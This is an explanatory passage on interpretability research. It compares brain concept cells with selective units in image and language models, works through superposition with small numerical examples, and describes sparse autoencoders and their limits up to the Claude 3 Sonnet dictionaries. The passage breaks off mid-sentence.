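The closest parallel to human concept cells came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the part of the model that processes images. They found a neuron that responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comics and drawings of him, spiders, and pictures of the word "spider", and compared it to the Halle Berry cell from the 2005 study. They found no exact counterpart to the Jennifer Aniston cell, but a neuron for the series *Friends* responded to her.

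Goh and colleagues examined a neuron for Donald Trump more thoroughly by labelling about 650 images from across its whole range of activations, not just the top. More than 90 percent of the images with the very strongest activations had to do with Trump. Politicians who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence, activated the neuron less strongly. Because the neurons also respond to associated things, the researchers avoided the term "grandmother neuron". They were also wary of "concept neuron", since it might lead people to read too much into the result.

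CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one. It can represent places this way too. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that the model could often identify a photograph as coming from San Francisco, although the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lay along a direction in the model's activations or in some more complicated shape.

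The significance of the parallel with the brain is debatable. In Feucht and Bau's notes, Feucht finds the comparison a little odd, because CLIP's training requires it to connect images with the meaning of their captions. She adds that Gabriel Kreiman, a co-author of the 2005 study, has since come to doubt that line of work. Similar responses to names and pictures also don't imply that the two systems use those responses in similar ways. When the researchers pasted the word "iPod" over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with 95.5 percent confidence, whereas a person would read the word and still see a meerkat.

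### Why the measure decides the answer

Researchers disagree about how selective artificial units are partly because they measure selectivity differently. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience. The index is (*m* − *r*)/(*m* + *r*), where *m* is a unit's average activation for the class of images that activates it most and *r* is its average for all other classes. It is 0 if the unit has no preference and 1 if only one class activates it. Other researchers take the 60 images that activate a unit most and count how many show the same thing. A much stricter measure is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from outside the class. A perfect grandmother cell would score 1 on this measure.

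Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied these measures and others to the same units. One of the researchers was Jeffrey Bowers, the defender of grandmother cells. They used 721,536 images that AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, had classified correctly. One of its units looked like a detector for Monarch butterflies, but the case for it varied greatly with the measure:

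| Measure for the "Monarch" unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Monarchs among the 60 strongest images | 59 (98 percent) |
| Share of all 1,241 Monarchs that are among those 60 | 5 percent |
| Monarchs that do not activate the unit at all | 72 |
| Images above the best threshold that are not Monarchs | Over 99 percent |

The index is high because it compares only averages. The unit's average activation for Monarchs was about 39, so an index of 0.92 implies an average of about 1.6 for everything else. But there are nearly 600 times as many other images as Monarchs, so if even a small fraction of them activate the unit strongly, they outnumber the Monarchs.

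For the unit in the last row, Gale and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the share of Monarchs above it minus the share of other images above it. This difference was 0.82. They also report a false-alarm rate of over 99 percent for the same unit, but that term normally means the share of other images that pass the threshold, which cannot be more than 18 percent if the difference is 0.82. If a tenth of the other images passed, that would be some 72,000 images, against at most 1,241 Monarchs.

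The airplane unit would look just as bad under this treatment. Its 85.6 percent accuracy gives equal weight to airplanes and everything else, but only two of the collection's 1,000 classes were airplanes. If the classes are equally large and the unit is equally accurate on airplanes and on other images, only about 1 in 85 images above the threshold would show an airplane. A unit can thus carry a lot of information about a concept and still be nearly useless as a detector when the concept is rare. The human recordings provide little evidence of how concept cells would perform, because the Aniston cell had to distinguish pictures of her from only 80 others.

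None of the AlexNet units that Gale and colleagues tested passed the strict test. When images were ranked by how strongly they activated a unit, at best only 8 percent of a class's images came ahead of all images from other classes. At each unit's best threshold, at least 96 percent of the images that passed showed something else. The researchers also looked at units that Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors in two newer networks, and found them no better. They concluded that no unit deserved the name "object detector", but granted that where to set the bar is a matter of terminology. They seem right about the name, but their conclusion leaves open what the units do respond to. The Monarch unit might respond to some visual feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other things.

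Bowers's group did find perfectly selective units in other networks. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018), Gale, Martin and Bowers trained small networks to sort artificial patterns, usually 500, into ten classes. They could test the units on every pattern, whereas a patient's neurons can't be tested on every possible stimulus. Up to about 10 percent of the units in the middle layer separated all the patterns of one class from all the others. The average number of such units rose from 18 to 74 when the researchers randomly disabled 90 percent of the layer at each step of training. They suggest that having several dedicated units for each class better protects a network against such losses, which resembles the localists' argument about spare copies of grandmother cells.

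The same questions arise for anything that gives one number per input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a framework for testing the names researchers give to units, therefore covers directions as well as single neurons.

### Whether selective units matter

A unit may be selective without doing anything important. Researchers can test this in an artificial network by setting the unit's activation to zero and seeing what changes.

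Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured how much worse the network became across all classes. If selective units matter most, removing them should do the most damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In a larger network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing less selective units tended to do more damage. Nearly all of this effect came from the early layers, and in the later ones selectivity and damage were unrelated. The researchers also found that batch normalisation, a standard training technique, made units less selective, even though networks trained with it were damaged less by the loss of units.

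Bau and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result in their 2020 study. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of the scene network by how much each one mattered for recognising ski resorts. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four units lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, but accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed, from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. When the researchers instead kept only those 20 units, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7 percent, while accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1 percent.

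The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Morcos and colleagues averaged the damage over all classes. In a network with 365 equally common classes, losing one class completely would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points, so an average can hide that loss. This can't be the whole explanation, since two of their networks had only ten classes. They also measured selectivity for classes, whereas the units in the scene network matched concepts that several classes share. A unit that responds only to snow helps to recognise any snowy scene, so its selectivity for any one class may be modest. Bau and colleagues found that the units that mattered to the most classes also matched nameable concepts most closely. Morcos and colleagues had warned that they had not tested selectivity for such features.

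Bau and colleagues also intervened on networks that generate pictures, where a unit's activation helps to produce an object instead of responding to it. In a network that generates pictures of churches, switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree area, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden. This partly reproduces what the surgeon did in Lettvin's story. Switching on 20 door units added doors, but only in plausible places, such as where there had been a window, and not in the sky. The rest of the network therefore uses these units as a sign of doors, but their effect also depends on the surroundings.

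### Neurons with several meanings

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Neuroscientists have a similar notion called mixed selectivity, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list with grandmother neurons among the problems that the two fields share. In the 2017 study by Bau and colleagues, one unit responded to horses and dogs, which are similar, but another responded to white ellipsoids and jets. Their method gave each unit only its best-scoring label, so the number of detectors reported does not show how many units responded to more than one concept.

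*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports on a sample of 50 CLIP neurons, of which the researchers judged 76 percent interpretable and 18 percent polysemantic. They could not interpret the other 6 percent. Language models also have both single-concept and polysemantic neurons. Feucht and Bau describe work by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers that could read only one or a few neurons at a time. They found neurons in the middle layers that seemed to represent a single thing, such as whether a text is Python code, and neurons in the early layers that responded to many different word sequences. Superposition is a common explanation for why one neuron responds to many things.

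A neuron can also appear to have different meanings depending on the text researchers use to study it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ranked sentences by how strongly they activated neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out or handling objects such as a document or a business card. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have confidently assigned the neuron a single, clear meaning.

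The researchers then tested how general the problem was. Two annotators looked for a common pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained a ranking's top sentences or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, compared with 14 percent of the sets of randomly selected sentences. But they also found one in 82 percent of the sets for random directions, which nobody would expect to stand for anything in particular. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

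Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space, and within a region, sentences on similar topics lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours with a shared theme. Similarly, most people in Italy's northernmost villages speak German, and many in Finland's speak Sámi, but "north" doesn't mean either language.

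This result contrasts with the rotation test on the image network, where random directions did much worse than neurons. Both the networks and the tests were different. Network Dissection counted only matches with a fixed list of concepts, whereas the annotators could accept any pattern they noticed. A convincing set of top examples is therefore weak evidence on its own. The evidence is much stronger if the pattern also holds in other collections and random directions fail the same test.

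### Grandmother cells in models of tables

Some researchers still look for single-concept neurons. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) describes a search for them in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Knauer and Rodner gave the model records from a hospital emergency department and had it predict four outcomes, such as whether a patient would die in hospital or need intensive care. They used the patients' diagnoses as the concepts.

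For each neuron and diagnosis, Knauer and Rodner calculated how much the neuron's activation reveals about whether a patient has the diagnosis, and how unusual that amount is compared with other neurons. A neuron's selectivity is the share of its total score that comes from one diagnosis, so a perfect grandmother cell would have a selectivity of 1. The highest value was 0.73, for a neuron linked to congenital malformations. The best neurons were statistically significant for only two of the four outcomes, and Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had found no grandmother cells.

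A follow-up, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), used a newer version of TabPFN and a better test of significance. The researchers shuffled the diagnoses among patients many times to see what scores chance alone would produce. Fewer than 1 percent of the neurons were significantly linked to a specific diagnosis. The highest-scoring ones were linked to depression, heart failure and other common conditions, and none to congenital malformations. This may be partly because the researchers had left out diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases.

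The selectivity values also depend heavily on the list of concepts. A neuron that was equally informative about every concept on the list would have a selectivity of 0.04 with the study's 24 broad categories of disease, but only 0.003 with its 354 narrow diagnoses. Knauer and colleagues did find higher values for the broad categories, and they warn that the measure does not account for concepts missing from the list.

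## How sparse autoencoders separate mixed concepts

When single neurons mix several concepts, each concept may still have its own direction in the network's activations. We would expect this under superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find such directions. It learns a long list of them, called a dictionary, and rebuilds another network's activations from a few active items on the list. Researchers call each item a feature, although the original network may not use it as a unit.

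### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts to keep track of. It could give concepts A and B a neuron each and ignore C. It could also spread three directions evenly around the plane, 120 degrees apart:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

A concept present at strength 2 adds twice its direction to the neurons' activations, which can be negative in this example. Each neuron now responds to more than one concept. The first neuron goes up for A and down for B and C, and the second goes up for B and down for C.

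A later layer can estimate how strongly a concept is present by measuring how far the point lies along that concept's direction. If only A is present, at strength 1, the point is (1, 0). The reading for A is 1, but the readings for B and C are −0.5 when they should be 0. These errors are called interference. If the layer then applies ReLU, a common rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, all three readings are correct.

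Two concepts at once are harder to read. With A and B both at strength 1, the point is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are only 0.5 each. With all three concepts at strength 1, the directions cancel out and the point is (0, 0), the same as when no concept is present.

Superposition therefore works better when the concepts rarely occur together. Suppose each concept is present with probability *p*, always at strength 1 and independently of the others. Measure the error as the squared difference between true and estimated strength, summed over the three concepts. Superposition makes no error when at most one concept is present, an error of 0.5 when two are, and an error of 3 when all three are, so its average error is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. A network that ignores C and always uses C's average strength as its estimate has an average error of *p*(1 − *p*). The two averages are equal when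 *p* is one third. Superposition is better below that, and ignoring C is better above it. When *p* is 5 percent, the average error is 0.004 with superposition and 0.048 when C is ignored. When *p* is 50 percent, the averages are 0.56 and 0.25.

A larger network with 512 neurons has only 512 directions at exact right angles to each other, but two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.04, compared with 0.5 in the small case. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Any two concepts can then interfere only slightly, though the interference still adds up if many are present at once.

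### Superposition in toy models

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested whether small networks learn such arrangements in training. They used lists of made-up concept strengths, each of which was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed each list into fewer neurons than the list had entries. It then rebuilt the list by using the same weights in reverse, adding a constant for each concept and applying ReLU. Errors on some concepts counted more than errors on others.

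In one experiment, the network had two neurons and five concepts of unequal importance. When every concept was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. A version without ReLU never stored more concepts than it had neurons. In the small case, this is because interference without ReLU would cause an error of 0.5 each time one concept appeared alone, more than the average error of a third from ignoring one of three equally common concepts.

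The networks switched abruptly between arrangements, and Elhage and colleagues compared these switches to phase changes such as melting. They also measured what share of a dimension each concept gets, by dividing the squared length of its direction by the total squared overlap of all concepts with that direction. In the small case, each concept's share is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, so three concepts fill two neurons. The researchers expected this triangle for three equally important, equally rare concepts in two dimensions. In networks with 400 concepts and 30 neurons, the shares clustered around a few fractions, including one half for opposite pairs, two thirds for triangles and three quarters for tetrahedra.

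Which concepts overlap depends on which ones occur together. The toy networks tended to store concepts at right angles if they always appeared together, and in opposite directions if they never did. Interference between two concepts does no harm if they never occur together, which could explain why polysemantic neurons often respond to largely unrelated things.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it is "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks, and thought the neat geometry was probably partly specific to their model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with every concept equally important. It distinguishes partial representation, in which concepts overlap and the network still drops some, from full representation, in which the network stores them all. The toy models show that superposition can arise in ordinary training when concepts are rare,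 but they can't show that any particular neuron in a language model mixes concepts for this reason.

Neurons can also mix concepts because doing so improves the model's predictions, even if the model never stores several concepts at once. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model can predict the right word there but must split its prediction among three words in the other contexts. Its average loss, the measure of error used to train language models, is 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss falls to 0.69. The researchers had hoped to build language models without polysemantic neurons by allowing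 very few neurons to be active at a time. They gave up partly because the neurons stayed mixed even when only one could fire.

### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain important for planning and following rules, also respond to mixtures. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from monkeys performing a memory task and found single neurons with mixed selectivity, meaning that each responded to several aspects of the task at once.

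A neuron with linear mixed selectivity adds up its responses to two things, while one with nonlinear mixed selectivity may respond only to a particular combination. As *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains, Rigotti and colleagues showed that nonlinear mixed selectivity increases the number of dimensions in the activity of a group of neurons, and the number of distinctions that a simple readout can make grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

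Suppose a monkey must press a button if it sees a face under rule 1 or a house under rule 2, but not otherwise. One neuron fires for faces and another fires under rule 2. A readout that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the two can't give the right answer, because the sum would have to be high when either neuron fires alone and low when both fire or neither does. Including a third neuron that only adds the two signals doesn't help. But if the third neuron fires only for a face under rule 2, the readout can add the first two signals and subtract twice the third, which gives 1 when the monkey should press and 0 when it shouldn't.

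Mixed selectivity therefore resembles superposition more in what an electrode records than in what the mixing achieves. Superposition fits many concepts into few dimensions, and its drawbacks come from the lack of space. Nonlinear mixed selectivity adds dimensions, which makes it easy for other neurons to read out combinations. It is still unclear how common nonlinear mixed selectivity is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity*, a later study that compared part of the prefrontal cortex with the posterior parietal cortex, found only a limited amount in both, though more in the prefrontal area.

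### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If concepts lie along overlapping directions, and only a few are present at a time, it may be possible to work backwards from the activations to the concepts. An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder calculates how active each feature is:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

The decoder then adds up the features' directions to rebuild the activations:

*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

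Training adjusts the SAE to make the following loss as small as possible, on average:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the list of activations from the network under study, for one token. In the small case, it has two numbers.
- *e*ᵢ is the list of encoder weights for feature number *i*. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results.
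- *b*ᵢ is the feature's bias, a single number. A negative bias acts as a threshold.
- *f*ᵢ is the feature's activation, which ReLU keeps from going below zero.
- *d*ᵢ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and *n* is the number of features in the dictionary.
- *c* is a fixed list of numbers that the decoder always adds.
- *x̂* is the rebuilt list, and ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² is the sum of the squared differences between it and the original.
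- λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets the penalty for each unit of feature activation.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to Claude 3 Sonnet and multiplied each activation in the sparsity penalty by the length of its direction. Otherwise, an SAE could lower the penalty without changing its output by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

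The SAE isn't given the concepts, so any match between its features and the concepts has to come from the penalty. In the small case, if usually only one concept is present, the points lie along three spokes. An SAE with one feature per spoke can rebuild concept B at strength 1 with a single activation of 1. An SAE whose features follow the neurons' axes can rebuild the same point just as well, but it needs activations of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37. Its penalty is 37 percent higher, so training moves the features towards the spokes. If all three concepts were usually present in varying amounts, the points would fill the plane instead of forming spokes.

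### What the encoder gets wrong

An SAE makes mistakes even when its directions are exactly right. The table below shows the small case with encoder weights equal to the three directions, every bias set to −0.5 and *c* set to zero.

| Concepts present | Activations of the two neurons | Readings for A, B, C before the bias | Feature activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 1.5, 0, 0 |
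| A at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| A at 2, B at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A is present alone at strength 2, the SAE activates the correct feature, but at a strength of 1.5. This underestimate is called shrinkage, and it follows from the loss. If a feature activates at strength *f* when the true strength is *s*, the loss is (*s* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = *s* − λ/2. With λ = 1, activating at the true strength of 2 gives a loss of 2, while activating at 1.5 gives a lower loss of 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. Shrinkage is proportionally larger for weak concepts. A strength of 2 shrinks by a quarter, a strength of 1 shrinks by half, and any strength of 0.5 or less becomes zero.

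When A and B are both present at strength 1, the SAE misses them both, because interference halves each reading and the bias removes what is left. A better encoder would not solve this at the same λ, because reporting both concepts correctly would add 2 to the loss in penalties, while reporting neither adds only 1 in error. With a small enough λ, reporting both would give the lower loss, but reducing λ also weakens the pressure that moves features towards the concepts.

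A slower method that rebuilt the point exactly, with as little total activation as possible, would find both A and B at strength 1. Bricken and colleagues tried several established methods of this kind, which search for the best combination. They chose the SAE's single step instead, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a more powerful method might recover information the network can't use, since the network's own layers can do only about as much in one step as an SAE's encoder. In the small case, a later layer that reads the three directions would also get A and B at only half strength. By this argument, some of an SAE's mistakes may resemble the network's own.

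The method depends on sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, points out that superposition helps a network only if concepts are rare enough to keep interference low. An SAE can therefore undo superposition under roughly the same condition that would lead a network to use it. But a concept present in half of all text would suit the method poorly, however important it is to the network.

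### From visual cortex to language models

The idea of rebuilding data from a few items on a learned list comes from vision research. Many cells in the primary visual cortex, called simple cells, respond to an edge or bar at a particular place, angle and scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked whether an efficient way of describing natural scenes would produce such responses. In the spirit of Barlow's second dogma, they looked for a code that keeps the information in an image but uses few elements at a time.

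They cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest, and described each patch as a weighted sum of 192 learned patterns. They minimised the error in the rebuilt patch plus a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns. One penalty they tried was the sum of the weights' sizes, the same kind as in the SAE loss above. After training on about 400,000 patches, the great majority of the patterns were small, oriented stripes, much like the preferred stimuli of simple cells. Principal components analysis, a standard method that has no such penalty, gave patterns that spread across the whole patch.

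Olshausen and Field also ran their method on artificial images made from known components, and it recovered the components even when they overlapped. This check is important because nobody knows the true components for natural images or for a language model. Their model had no encoder, so it searched step by step for the best weights for each patch. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), dealt with the case that matters for superposition, in which there are more components than the data have dimensions.

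Language researchers used the method well before current language models. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. In a 2012 study by Brian Murphy and colleagues, a score for how well people could make sense of each entry rose from 46 to 92 percent when the lists were sparse. In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to BERT. Lee Sharkey and colleagues then used SAEs on a small language model in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*, and Cunningham's group and the team at Anthropic developed the approach in parallel.

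### The features in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues studied a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They collected 8 billion lists of activations from these neurons and trained SAEs on them, with 512 to 131,072 features. Most of their analysis concerns the SAE with 4,096 features.

One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active. This share, a measure of the feature's specificity, rose with the strength of the activation, from 25 percent when the feature was barely active to 98 percent at activations above 5. The feature's sensitivity was lower. In some samples it did not respond to the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different Arabic feature was active instead.

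No single neuron matched the feature. The researchers looked for neurons with Arabic script among the 20 examples that activated them most strongly, and found only one, with a single Arabic example. The neuron whose activity most resembled the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, as the toy models would suggest, since a text is rarely in two languages at once. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at its highest value made the model produce text that fitted the feature's label.

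The researchers had picked this example because Arabic script is easy to identify automatically. To judge more typical features, one of them rated samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, and looked at weak as well as strong activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature sample scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The comparison is informative because polysemantic neurons are usually easiest to recognize from their weak activations, but it relies on one rater, who was also an author.

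The main dictionary captured only part of what the layer did. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's rebuilt version, the model kept 79 percent of the layer's benefit to its predictions. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5 percent. In the main dictionary, 168 features responded to none of 100 million examples, and 292 others responded to fewer than one in a million.

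Larger dictionaries also divided concepts more finely, a process called feature splitting. With 512 features, the SAE had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, it had three. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third made sense only after the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that contained ordinary text. Nobody had thought to look for this distinction, so a search for a chosen concept would have missed it. Feature splitting also makes it hard to say how many concepts the model has, because the count changes with the size of the dictionary.

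These results led the team to revise the picture from the toy models, where directions spread out evenly to avoid interference. In the language model, related features had directions that were close together, probably because they have similar effects on the next word. The team also took seriously the possibility that some concepts need several dimensions rather than a single direction.

### TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and transcoders

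Later versions of the SAE mostly change how it enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* most active features for each token, setting the rest to zero. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes the activations to be smaller. In the small case, with *k* = 2 and no bias, the SAE recovers concept A at strength 2 as 2. But when A and B are both present at strength 1, it still recovers each as 0.5, because interference causes that error, not the penalty.

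A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature. It sets activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged, whereas a negative bias also reduces the activations it lets through. In the small case, a threshold of 0.4 gives the same results as TopK. The number of active features can vary from token to token, which suits text where some words carry more meaning than others.

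Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, address a different set of problems. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe three ways in which the pressure for sparsity can distort a dictionary:

- A broad feature splits. A feature for punctuation might break up into separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general.
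- A specific feature absorbs part of a general one. A feature for numbers might stop responding to dates once another feature covers them. Its label would still look right, but it would have gaps in its sensitivity that are hard to notice.
- Two concepts that often occur together merge into one feature, such as "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle".

In the small case, merging concepts can reduce the total activation. If A and B often appear together at strength 1, the SAE can add a fourth feature along (0.5, 0.87), the exact direction of their combination. This feature can rebuild the point with an activation of 1, while separate features for A and B would need a total of 2.

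A Matryoshka SAE rebuilds the activations several times, first with only a small group of features at the start of its list and then with larger and larger groups. Because the first group must rebuild them reasonably well alone, it tends to learn broad concepts, and later features can add detail without replacing the earlier ones. According to Martin-Linares and Ling, tests on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, showed much less splitting, absorption and merging than in other SAEs. They add that the features can still be redundant and can differ from one training run to the next.

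An SAE rebuilds the activations it receives, so its features describe what is present at one point in the network. A transcoder instead learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, again with few active features. Its features therefore describe steps in the layer's computation, and researchers can use them to trace how one feature leads to another.

### Back to recordings from brains

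Sparse autoencoders have since returned to neuroscience. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ba (2025) describes DUNL, a method he and his colleagues at Harvard developed for recordings of neurons. It treats a neuron's activity over time as the sum of a few typical response shapes, each occurring at certain moments and with a certain strength. Dopamine neurons, for example, respond both to how noticeable an event is and to its value. DUNL separated these two parts of the response in individual neurons on single trials, without averaging over repetitions. Ba describes such neurons as encoding several concepts in superposition, but DUNL separates the parts by their timing and shape within one neuron, whereas a language model's SAE looks for patterns across many neurons. He also points out that a person still has to label the components, and asks whether they are the true ones.

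*Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) took a less direct approach, applying a TopK SAE to an existing transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The transformer had been trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice, and it used a mouse's brain activity to predict such things as the direction of moving stripes on a screen. The SAE turned 64 of the transformer's internal numbers into 192 features. With the SAE in place, the transformer's accuracy on the stripes fell slightly, from about 45 percent to just above 40 percent.

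The typical feature was active for 40 percent of the combinations of direction and flicker speed, compared with 90 percent for the typical original unit. Freeman and colleagues take this as evidence that the SAE finds meaningful features. But a TopK SAE switches off most of its features on every input, which accounts for some of the difference. The features also come from a model of the recordings, so they are at best indirect evidence about the code the mouse's neurons use.

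### Labels written by other models

A dictionary with thousands or millions of features is too large for people to label. Researchers therefore have another language model label the features, using a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023. Bricken and colleagues showed Claude examples of text with a feature's activation on each token, and asked it to describe what the feature responds to. Given only that description, Claude then predicted the feature's activation on each token of new text. The score was the rank correlation between the predicted and true activations over 60 passages of nine tokens each.

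A description's score depends on the text used to test it. Bills and colleagues mixed the strongest examples with random text, where a rare feature is hardly ever active. A description can then score well by only distinguishing very strong activations from zero. Bricken and colleagues drew half of their passages from the full range of activations, so a description also had to account for weak ones. Claude still predicted the activations of features significantly better than those of neurons. In a second test, Claude used the descriptions to judge which tokens a feature or neuron makes more likely to come next. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

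A description can pass such tests and still fit other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed a public collection of 722 labelled features from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features. On average, knowing a feature's label still left about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven features.

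Some of this overlap is harmless, because the features come from two models and many layers, and a network may well represent plural nouns in more than one place. But the 101 features were spread over 18 such places, an average of five or six in each. The notes that came with the labels suggest that these features differed. For instance, one responded in algebra and another in scientific texts.

People wrote the labels in this collection. McCann did not measure the overlap among labels written by models, but he expects it to be at least as large, because models also write short descriptions and usually see fewer examples. That is plausible, though the collection may exaggerate the overlap. Nearly all of its most common labels concern singular and plural nouns and verbs or the pronouns "he" and "she", so it seems to cover a few grammatical topics in great depth. A random sample from a large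 dictionary would probably be more varied.

The usual score can't detect the problem because it only measures how well a description predicts its own feature's activations. "Plural nouns" could score highly for all 101 features. McCann proposes a test that compares each feature with its closest neighbours. The test would give a model two texts, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and the model would choose the one that better fits the description. If both features respond to plural nouns, the model would do no better than chance with the description "plural nouns". The test would need roughly 32 times as many model judgements as the usual score, and McCann has not yet run it.

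## What activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature

Bricken and colleagues had found interpretable features in a tiny one-layer language model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported applying the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic had released that March. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is one of millions they found. Its full name, 34M/31164353, means item 31,164,353 in a dictionary of about 34 million features.

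### The three dictionaries

The researchers trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer numbers per token than a layer has neurons, so training takes less compute. They also suspected that large models often spread one concept over several layers. The residual stream adds up the output of all earlier layers, so it should at least combine what those layers contribute to a concept.

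| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | About 2% | About 1 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | About 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | About 65% | About 12 million |

The researchers counted a feature as dead if it was not active on any of 10 million sample tokens. A feature for something extremely rare could meet this definition and still be meaningful, but the researchers expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead features.

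Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, so the average live feature in the largest dictionary was active on fewer than one token in 40,000. Even so, 300 is high for the field. In *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, Burget (2024) recalled a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 for most models. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the middle layer's original activations, so the dictionaries missed up to 35 percent.

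### Finding one feature among millions

Nobody can read through 12 million features, so Templeton and colleagues mostly started from a concept. They gave the model a short text about it, looked at which features were most active on a particular word, and used labels written by a language model to see at a glance what each one might be. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features respond to:

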